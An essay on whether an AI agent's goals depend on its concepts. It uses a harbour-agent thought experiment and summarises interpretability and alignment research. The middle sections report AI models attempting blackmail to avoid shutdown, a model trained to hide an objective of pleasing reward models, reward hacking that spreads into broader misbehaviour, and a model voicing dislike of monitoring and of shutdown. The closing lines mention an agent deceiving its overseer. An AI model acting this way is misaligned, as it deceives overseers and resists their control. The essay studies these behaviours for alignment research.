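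Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, but after the swap it answered 6. On 50 prompts with a similar unspoken step, a swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the direction for "ant" contained some of the direction for "6". Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the animal concept to work out the number.

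The same swap can change several answers. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But in a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the method succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The lens also covers only concepts that are a single unit in the model's vocabulary, so a concept such as "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words.

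In one experiment, the model saw a record of choices between A and B that ended with A, and read that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat its last choice or switch, then answer with one letter. The lens showed "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one, and exchanging these concepts reversed the model's choice in both cases. This is weak evidence of a new goal, because the edit replaced the plan itself, which can change the choice without changing the goal.

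Another experiment raises a problem for editing φ in a language model. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its concept of Spanish with its concept of French while it read the question that followed. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages.

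A language model may represent the same thing in more than one way, and different processes may use different representations. The harbour agent, by contrast, has a single concept of a fish, which its goal function reads. An engineer who edited "fish" in a language model might change its answers and deliberate plans but not its routine behaviour. The concept-dependence argument still applies, but φ has to be the representation the goal uses, which may not be the one behind the model's answers.

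### Removing the thought that it's a test

The researchers also used the lens on a blackmail scenario. Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. In 180 trials it never attempted blackmail, and in 71 percent of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". After that, the model called the situation a test in 3 percent of trials and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

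The edit seems to have changed what the model believed about its situation rather than given it a worse goal. An agent might always have preferred blackmail to being shut down, and held back only because it thought someone was checking. To apply the outcome-ranking test, we would have to specify in each outcome whether the executive was real and whether anyone was watching. Removing 28 directions throughout the scenario could also have disturbed other reasoning, such as caution about untested actions. The model still refused in most of the edited trials, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong.

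### A goal of pleasing reward models

For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues built a model whose goal depends much more clearly on a learned concept. A *reward model* is a network that scores a chatbot's answers during training, usually as a stand-in for human raters. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they trained the model to believe that reward models share a fixed set of biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. They also trained it to cater to these biases and hide this from users. They then tested whether teams of auditors could discover the hidden objective.

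Suppose this model adds chocolate to a recipe for banana bread. It might be trying to please reward models, with chocolate as a means, or training might have left it with a habit of adding chocolate. New knowledge should affect these two kinds of model differently:

| What drives the model | It learns that reward models now dislike chocolate | It reads about a bias that training never rewarded it for exploiting |
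|---|---|---|
| **Pleasing reward models** | It leaves the chocolate out | It exploits the new bias |
| **A habit of adding chocolate** | It goes on adding chocolate | It ignores the new bias |

The last column is more informative because a model can't have formed a habit of doing something that training never rewarded. If it exploits a bias it knows about only from documents, it is probably using that knowledge to pursue a more general goal. The new fact would then have changed only how the model pursues that goal, like the news that stretching prevents injuries.

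A different edit would change the model's goal. Suppose new documents taught the model that customers who rate its answers also count as reward models. Answer A would get high ratings from ten scoring networks, while answer B would get them from four networks and eight customers. Before the edit, the model would score the answers at 10 and 4, and afterwards at 10 and 12. It would switch to answer B without learning anything new about how networks or customers rate answers. This edit adds members to the category, whereas the harbour correction removed them.

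The Jacobian lens gives some evidence that Marks and colleagues' model represents its objective in these terms. The words "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, both for recipes and for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. But this experiment only read the concepts and didn't remove them, so it doesn't show whether the model's answers depended on them. The concept "Spanish" was also active when the model continued the Spanish passage, yet swapping it made no difference.

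### Beliefs about AI systems

An assistant also has a concept of what AI assistants are like. If its goal is something like "act as a good AI assistant would", teaching it something new about AI assistants could change what it pursues.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced the models' misalignment score from 45 percent to 9 percent, while adding documents about misbehaving ones raised it noticeably. Later training to make the models useful weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

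Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to instil compassion for animals in a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on about 3,000 documents that presented this compassion as something helpful, honest and harmless AI systems naturally develop, but never told the model to care about animals. The model then scored 77 percent on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40 percent after training on questions and compassionate answers instead. The documents also made the model more compassionate towards people.

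The comparison was uneven, however, because the first model was trained on about 5.1 million tokens (words and pieces of words) and the second on 0.19 million. The advantage also disappeared after the researchers trained the models on 5,000 unrelated examples. Another AI graded the answers to 26 questions, so the main result concerns how a model discusses animals and may not predict how it would treat them.

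Both experiments fit the idea that a model keeps the goal of being a good assistant while its concept of an assistant changes. They also fit a simpler explanation, that models imitate the text they are given. Without a marked goal function, it's hard to tell these explanations apart.

Training a model to describe itself differently can also change the preferences it expresses. In *Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, to say that it is. The model then expressed preferences that weren't in its training data. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), it expressed dislike of having its reasoning monitored, sadness about being shut down, and a desire for lasting memory and more autonomy. It also claimed to deserve moral consideration. The effect was smaller in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, and the trained models remained cooperative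 on practical tasks.

GPT-4.1's values may already have included not shutting down a conscious being without good reason. If so, the training put the model itself into the category "conscious being", much as the harbour agent's training put dolphins into "fish". Researchers could check this by asking the original model how people should treat an AI that is definitely conscious. If its answers matched the trained model's, the training probably didn't change the model's general values.

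We would still have to decide whether the model had learned a fact about itself or changed what a category includes. The training gave it no new information about how its network works, which suggests that it changed the category. But someone who thinks consciousness is a fact beyond how a network works could say that the model had changed its belief about that fact.

### When the stated belief changes and the behaviour doesn't

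Researchers can use reward hacking to test whether a new belief changes more than a model's answers. Models that learn to cheat on coding tasks can also start to misbehave in unrelated situations, for instance by helping people with harmful plans. This is called *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training causes broad misbehaviour. A possible explanation is that the model has learned from human text to connect cheating with being a bad sort of assistant. If so, changing that connection should prevent the broader misbehaviour.

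A prompt can achieve this. In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but elsewhere it behaves about as well as models that never learned to. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether training on synthetic documents beforehand could have the same effect. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents they had written, which present reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses in tests.

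The documents seemed to work. The model described reward hacking favorably when questioned, applied this view to related tasks and defended it in debates. It also approved more of the cheating answers it would later learn to give.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, which the model could pass by cheating. They measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Eight came from simulated conversations, one from a scenario where the model could blackmail someone to block a monitoring system, and one from a scenario where it could frame a colleague. Models that had read the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 in four training runs. Models that had not read them scored 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs, so the documents had increased misalignment (p = 0.008).

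Some of this difference existed before the models learned to cheat, because the documents alone increased misbehaviour in the blackmail scenario. But the difference remained when the researchers left that scenario out (p = 0.016). The document-trained models also learned to cheat sooner, though both groups were cheating almost all the time by the end. When the researchers fixed the tests so that no model could cheat, the document-trained models ended up less misaligned than those that had learned to cheat.

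Training a model on documents can change what it learns later if the documents create a connection it doesn't already have. Jose and Stastny trained another model on about 19,000 documents linking reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that an action's results determine whether it is right. After this model learned to cheat, it gave consequentialist reasons for its moral judgements much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone. The researchers suggest that breaking an old connection is harder because the model learned it from far more text than they used. They tested only one base model and one set of coding problems, and a larger or more specific collection of documents might break an old connection.

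Jose and Stastny also suggest that the documents may have strengthened the link between cheating and misbehaviour. There is a possible parallel in a different model, which was trained on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks. Even before that model had any practice at cheating, the Jacobian lens showed that "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were active when it began to answer ordinary coding requests.

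The prompt may have changed the model's estimate of what its developers wanted while leaving its concept of cheating the same. A model that cheats after its developers allow it to is following instructions, so it has less reason to act like a disobedient assistant in other situations. The prompt's success therefore doesn't prove that a better concept of cheating would have prevented the damage.

*Counterfactual reflection training* shows that changing what a model would say can sometimes change what it does. The researchers who developed the Jacobian lens interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical reflections suited to the situation. They never trained it to behave better in the tasks. They then tested it without interruptions in cases where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. Its average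 dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real.

Concepts such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more active while the model read these cases. When the researchers removed 176 such concepts, the model's dishonesty rose back to 0.22, while the same removal left the original model at 0.25. On a second test, about following secret instructions to deceive users, the removal raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23. It also raised the original model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so the removed concepts had already been lowering the score somewhat before the new training.

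Reflection training seems to have made the model apply its concept of honesty in more situations without changing what counts as honest. An edit like the harbour engineer's would leave the model's goal of being honest as strong as before, but change the concept so that reporting an invented bug counts as honest. Researchers could then test whether the model reports one.

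## Does this dependence erase the difference between knowing and caring?

A language model can know what honesty is and still report an invented bug as real. People who worry about AI often make the more general claim that a system could understand human values well without caring about them. The concept-dependence argument seems to undermine this claim, because if an agent's goal changes whenever it learns better concepts, perhaps there is no real distinction between what it understands and what it cares about.

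We can check by giving two agents the same concepts but different goals. Suppose a poacher copies the harbour agent, including its camera, training and concept of a fish, but gives the copy a goal function that counts fish in his nets. The north basin holds 10 tuna, and the south basin holds 4 tuna and 8 dolphins. Each agent has time to reach only one basin.

| Concept of a fish | Protector | Poacher's agent |
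|---|---|---|
| **Includes dolphins** | Frees the south basin (12 against 10) | Nets the south basin (12 against 10) |
| **True fish only** | Frees the north basin (10 against 4) | Nets the north basin (10 against 4) |

Correcting the concept sends both agents to the other basin, so both effective goals depend on that concept. But the correction doesn't make the two agents more alike, because the protector still frees whatever it counts as fish and the poacher's agent still nets them.

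### Attitude and content

Philosophers call beliefs and desires *propositional attitudes*. The *content* of each is a proposition, such as that the fish in the basin are alive, and the *attitude* is the stance someone takes towards it. A person can believe that the fish are alive, want them to be alive, or suppose it for the sake of argument, and the content is the same each time. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) argues that we need to know both the content and the attitude to understand an AI system. It matters a great deal whether the system believes that a war has broken out or has war as its goal.

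The philosopher David Lewis suggested recording someone's attitudes on a form with blanks for the attitude, its strength and a sentence that gives its content. Redrawing the category "fish" changes the content of every belief or desire whose sentence uses the word, but it doesn't turn a belief into a desire, or a desire to protect fish into a desire to catch them.

Not everyone accepts that AI systems have beliefs, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that there is no agreed theory of what a belief is. Chalmers avoids the dispute by using a broader notion that doesn't require a mind, so that a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70 whether or not it believes or wants anything. Some philosophers tie desire to feeling. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that if desire requires pleasure, and AI systems can't be conscious, then they can't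 have desires. On that view, an AI might know a great deal and be unable to care about any of it, which would make the difference between knowing and caring even greater. But the paper finds that most theories don't require consciousness for desire, and that many of them imply that agents built on language models have both beliefs and desires.

Researchers need different evidence for content and attitude. According to Chalmers, theories of what an internal state represents usually appeal to the information it carries, its use, or both. In the two harbour agents, the same animals activate the state for "fish", so a probe trained to detect that state would work equally well on both. To tell the agents apart, a researcher could activate the state artificially and see whether the agent opens a gate or drops a net. Chalmers observes that existing probes find belief-like states and don't obviously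 extend to goals. A researcher who trains a probe for the position of a game piece can check its output against the board, but has no comparable record of what the system wants.

Chalmers also describes a case in which a system promotes something it may have no concept of. Researchers found a feature in a language model that is active when the model flatters people. The model might have flattery as a goal, or it might flatter people out of habit, without using the concept. So a system can reliably bring something about without understanding it, but it can't have a goal like the harbour agent's without the concepts that goal uses.

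### What a capable agent has to know

The poacher could copy the protector's knowledge because the harbour agent stores it separately from its goal. A trained agent might have knowledge that is useful only for its own goal. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that an agent that is good at many different goals can't have only this kind of knowledge.

Their agent takes a goal as input and then chooses actions. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as finding an engineer and then raising the alarm, or a choice between several such sequences. Two numbers, *n* and δ, describe how good the agent is. For every goal of up to *n* steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this one succeeds at least 40 percent of the time.

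Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can give such an agent different goals and watch its choices can estimate how likely each action is to lead to each result. When δ is small and *n* is large, the error in these estimates scales roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate world model if it can handle long enough sequences.

The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose a pump sends trapped fish north 70 percent of the time, and we want to discover that number from the agent's behaviour. We ask the agent to run the pump ten times and have the fish go north either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. Its first action commits it to one of these goals. The better choice is "more than 6" when *k* is 6, with a 65 percent chance of success, and "at most 7" when *k* is 7, with a 62 percent chance. A competent agent therefore switches its choice between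 *k* = 6 and *k* = 7, so we can infer that the pump sends the fish north about seven times in ten. More runs make the estimate more precise.

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. The probabilities became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

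The same agent could accept the goal "free the fish" and later "net the fish", using the same knowledge of the pump for both. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model can in principle be used for any well-defined objective without more data. If this carries over to real systems, developers can't make a broadly capable AI safe by training it only for good purposes and hoping it never learns what it would need for bad ones.

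The theorem doesn't apply to every agent. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover any of these probabilities from the choices of an agent that is good only at immediate outcomes. A specialist may learn little beyond what its one task needs. The proof also takes the list of states as given and assumes that the agent can see which one it is in. It therefore separates an agent's predictions from its goals but doesn't explain where its concepts come from. Two general agents that divide the harbour into different states could both satisfy the theorem, each with an accurate model in its own terms.

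### The obliqueness thesis

Many arguments about AI risk rely on the *orthogonality thesis*. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, distinguishes two forms. The weak form is only that such agents are possible. The strong form is that, in addition, building an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than it has to be given how hard the goal itself is to compute.

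Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the strong form and doubts the weak one. She also rejects *diagonality*, her name for the opposite view that all final goals converge as intelligence increases. According to her *obliqueness thesis*, agents don't divide neatly into a part that converges with more intelligence and a part that is independent of it. Greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones.

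One of her arguments concerns ontologies:

1. As agents become more intelligent, they tend to adopt more realistic ontologies.
2. The most natural way to state a goal is in terms of an ontology.
3. An agent's goal is therefore correlated with its intelligence, because its ontology depends on one and affects the other.
4. Nobody knows a satisfactory way to carry an old goal over to a new ontology, and there may not be one.

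Taylor's example is paperclips, which seem a natural thing to want for a mind of roughly human intelligence. A mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics might find the category odd. At the other extreme, an animal that can't do mathematics won't value elegant proofs.

Her argument works well against the strong form of orthogonality. Taylor takes this form to mean that the program for an intelligent agent is about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal, each written separately. But a goal can reuse the agent's concepts, which makes the program shorter. If the harbour agent already distinguishes true fish from dolphins, an engineer can write "count the true fish" in one line. Otherwise, the engineer also has to describe gills and tails. So some combinations of mind and goal are easier to build than others.

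However, the poacher's goal function also shrinks to one line once the agent has the concept of a true fish. Taylor describes a correlation between an agent's intelligence and the terms in which it states its goal. That correlation doesn't make an intelligent agent more likely to protect fish than to net them, and that is the part of orthogonality that matters most for the distinction between knowing and caring.

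Another of Taylor's arguments might link knowing to caring more closely. She claims that intelligent agents notice more symmetries between the things they value and adjust their values to fit. For example, the protector might learn that dolphins suffer in a draining basin much as tuna do, and start saving them too. This seems to happen to people, and Taylor finds it hard to describe as a new belief and an unchanged value. But a poacher could notice that dolphin meat sells for the same price as tuna and start netting dolphins. Both extended their goal to a similar case, and the similarity that seemed relevant to each depended on the goal they started with.

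### Replies to Taylor

Yudkowsky defends orthogonality with a thought experiment in which someone offers you something you value enormously for each paperclip you make. You would be able to work out how to make a great many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same knowledge, so it wouldn't have to be any less intelligent than you. Taylor accepts most of this but says the argument replaces a value with a belief about payment, which is possible because beliefs and values can compensate for each other. She adds that the agent will eventually have to decide what counts as a paperclip, and that its answer will depend partly on how much it has thought. That is a good objection to the idea of a fixed goal, but it doesn't give the agent any reason to want human welfare instead of paperclips.

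One of several people who replied to Taylor argued that the weak form survives, because an arbitrarily intelligent agent could still have any coherent goal over an ontology that closely matches reality. Taylor's argument is compatible with this unless some goals make no sense in a realistic ontology, which she thinks possible. One such goal may be maximising happy years in Newton's universal time.

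Another questioned whether a limited agent's goals have to be tractable, since people often want things they have no idea how to achieve. Taylor answered that she meant an agent has to be able to represent what it wants. Someone can hope for a cure for a disease without knowing how to find one, but they need some concept of the disease.

A third commenter argued that alignment still matters as much as ever if superintelligent systems don't all end up with the same values. The commenter also suggested that a general procedure for translating a goal into any new ontology may exist, and considered the failure to find one weak evidence that it doesn't. Taylor replied that new theories in physics distort old goals, as the fifth cell did for the corridor agent, and that the choice among distortions looks more like a preference. She thinks this makes it impossible to align a superintelligence with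 the values people already have. That conclusion seems too strong, because an inexact translation can still preserve most of what someone cared about, as the translation of "year" does for anyone who never travels near the speed of light.

Neither side has a way to measure how far intelligence constrains values. Taylor guesses that the angle between the two is only about 3 degrees, so that values almost follow intelligence, though she admits she doesn't know exactly what that number means. One commenter suggests 60 degrees.

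### Do goals create the concepts?

The harbour agent had its concept of a fish before anyone gave it a goal. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose instead that an agent's concepts and values arise together from its goal. If they are right, the protector and the poacher's agent couldn't fully share a concept, because each would sort the harbour according to its own goal.

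They start from examples of attention. Someone crossing a busy road needs to represent the crossing and the signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to know which cars are taxis and which taxis are free. They also draw on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century. He argued that we group different objects as cups because they serve the same purpose, such as drinking, not because they share an underlying nature.

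Amir and colleagues define an *experience* as a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. If the agent ranks two distributions as equally good, they belong to the same *telic state*, from the Greek word for an end or purpose. In symbols, the telic states for a goal g are

S_g = Δ(H) / ~g

Here Δ(H) is the set of all distributions over experiences, and ~g means "equally good according to g". The slash divides the set into groups whose members are equally good.

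In their example, a person can walk to the park by any of six routes. If she only wants to reach the park, all six belong to one telic state. If she also wants coffee on the way, they divide into the routes that pass her café and those that don't. Similarly, the original harbour agent gives a score of 12 both to saving 12 tuna and to saving 4 tuna plus 8 dolphins, so the two outcomes belong to one telic state for that agent.

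We can sort outcomes this way for any agent that has a goal, so the existence of telic states doesn't prove that the goal created the agent's concepts. The harbour agent's telic states come from its concept map and fish counter together. An engineer who built those two parts separately could still work out the telic states afterwards.

In the framework, some knowledge is also independent of the goal. To know which experiences its actions will produce, the agent needs a model of its environment. Amir and colleagues assume that this model is fixed and set aside how the agent learns or revises it. A protector and a poacher could therefore have the same model of the harbour but different telic states. The difference between knowing and caring would then be the difference between the model and the goal, even if their everyday categories mixed the two.

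In one simulation by Amir and colleagues, the agent's abilities alter its goal. The agent takes 30 random steps along a line, and its goal is to finish near position 2 and away from position −2. It can change its behaviour only a little at a time. When the researchers moved the target to 2.5, the agent could not reach it in a single change, so their algorithm added an intermediate group of outcomes and ranked it above the starting behaviour but below the target. The agent could then reach the target in two changes. It had acquired a new preference because of what it was able to do, but as a means to a goal it already had.

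### Does this describe trained networks?

Amir and colleagues draw most of their evidence from studies of brains. For instance, some of the cells that map an animal's surroundings shift their activity towards places where the animal expects a reward. Amir and colleagues describe their own predictions about the brain as speculative, and their worked examples are small mathematical tasks rather than trained networks.

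Some AI agents use descriptions that depend on the goal. *The Synergy of LLMs & RL Unlocks Offline Learning* (2024) describes an optional step in which a language model reads an observation together with a goal and writes a simplified description. In a grid world, this description treats irrelevant objects as walls and leaves out the colour of open doors. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' learned summaries keep different information for different kinds of task. When a task involves finding and moving an object, the summary records which containers the agent has searched, what it is carrying and where the object has to go. Hiding parts of these summaries lowered success rates by up to 36.1 percentage points.

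In the grid-world system, though, the goal affects only what the language model writes down. A model that leaves out a door's colour still has the concept of colour, and would mention the colour if the goal were to find a red door. Its developers trained it to predict text long before anyone gave it this goal. Zhou and colleagues' frozen image encoder also had its concepts before it had a goal. Telic states probably better describe a small agent trained from scratch on one reward, because its training does not favour learning distinctions that never affect that reward.

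Other designers try to separate goals from descriptions. The prompt in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) instructs a language model to take the goal only from the task description. Facts about the current state may affect how the model words the goal and how finely it divides things, but they must not add new requirements. This rule is hard to follow when a finer division splits a category that the goal uses, as it did with "fish".

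### Concepts that describe and judge at once

Amir and colleagues present their theory as an alternative to the sharp separation of facts from values, which they trace to David Hume's warning against inferring what ought to be from what is. Putnam, whom they don't discuss, attacked the same separation, and someone who replied to Taylor noticed that her argument resembles his. Putnam's best-known example is the word "cruel". A historian who says that a king's cruelty caused a rebellion is explaining the rebellion and also condemning the king. Putnam argued that we can't split such a word into a neutral description and a separate expression of disapproval, because we can't say which acts are cruel without relying on the evaluation. He still thought it useful to distinguish facts from values for some purposes, as long as nobody treats the distinction as absolute.

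If Putnam is right, an AI can learn what "cruel" means only by learning how people evaluate actions, not from a list of physical features. This might seem to imply that an AI that understands cruelty must already disapprove of it.

A skilled bully understands cruelty. He can tell which remark will hurt most, even in situations he has never met before, and chooses it for that reason. To apply the word "cruel" correctly, he has to grasp what other people object to, but he doesn't have to object to it himself. Similarly, people have the concept of a cup because they drink, but someone who isn't thirsty can still recognise one. Human concerns shaped many of the concepts that a language model learns from human text. Those concepts are therefore useful for stating a humane goal, but learning them doesn't give the model that goal.

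### What understanding makes possible

An agent's understanding limits its goals by limiting the rankings it can express. Suppose a basin holds one group of tuna and one group of dolphins, and each group either lives or dies. An agent with a single category for both can describe the result as "all live", "some live" or "none live". It can rank these three descriptions in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, if we leave out ties. Once it can tell the groups apart, "some live" divides into "only the tuna live" and "only the dolphins live", so it has four descriptions and can rank them in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways.

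Only once the agent can distinguish dolphins from tuna can it care more about dolphins than about tuna. It can then also wish harm on dolphins in particular. Of the 24 rankings, 12 put saving only the dolphins above saving only the tuna, and 12 put it below. These are counts of the goals the agent could have, not estimates of which ones training is likely to produce, but the agent's ability to draw the distinction doesn't favour either half of the rankings.

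Human values work the same way. A system with no concept of autonomy can't have the goal of respecting people's autonomy, although a reward signal might train it to behave as if it did. A system that has the concept could aim to respect autonomy or undermine it, or could simply ignore it. So an AI could understand human values without caring about them, but an AI that doesn't understand them can care about them only in a rough or mistaken way.

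An AI could therefore fail people in two ways that call for different remedies. Its goal might use a poor version of the right concept, as the harbour agent's did from the harbour master's point of view. Teaching it a better concept would help, provided its goal function uses the new version. Or its goal might not refer to what people value at all, in which case teaching it more about their values wouldn't change what it was trying to do.

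Designers can also choose a goal that uses the agent's understanding, such as doing what the harbour master would want. Everything the agent learns about her then helps it to serve her better. The designers, or the training, first had to give it that goal, although it may look as if knowledge alone had made it care. An agent whose goal was to keep her from checking the gates would study her just as closely, and the same knowledge would make it better at deceiving her.
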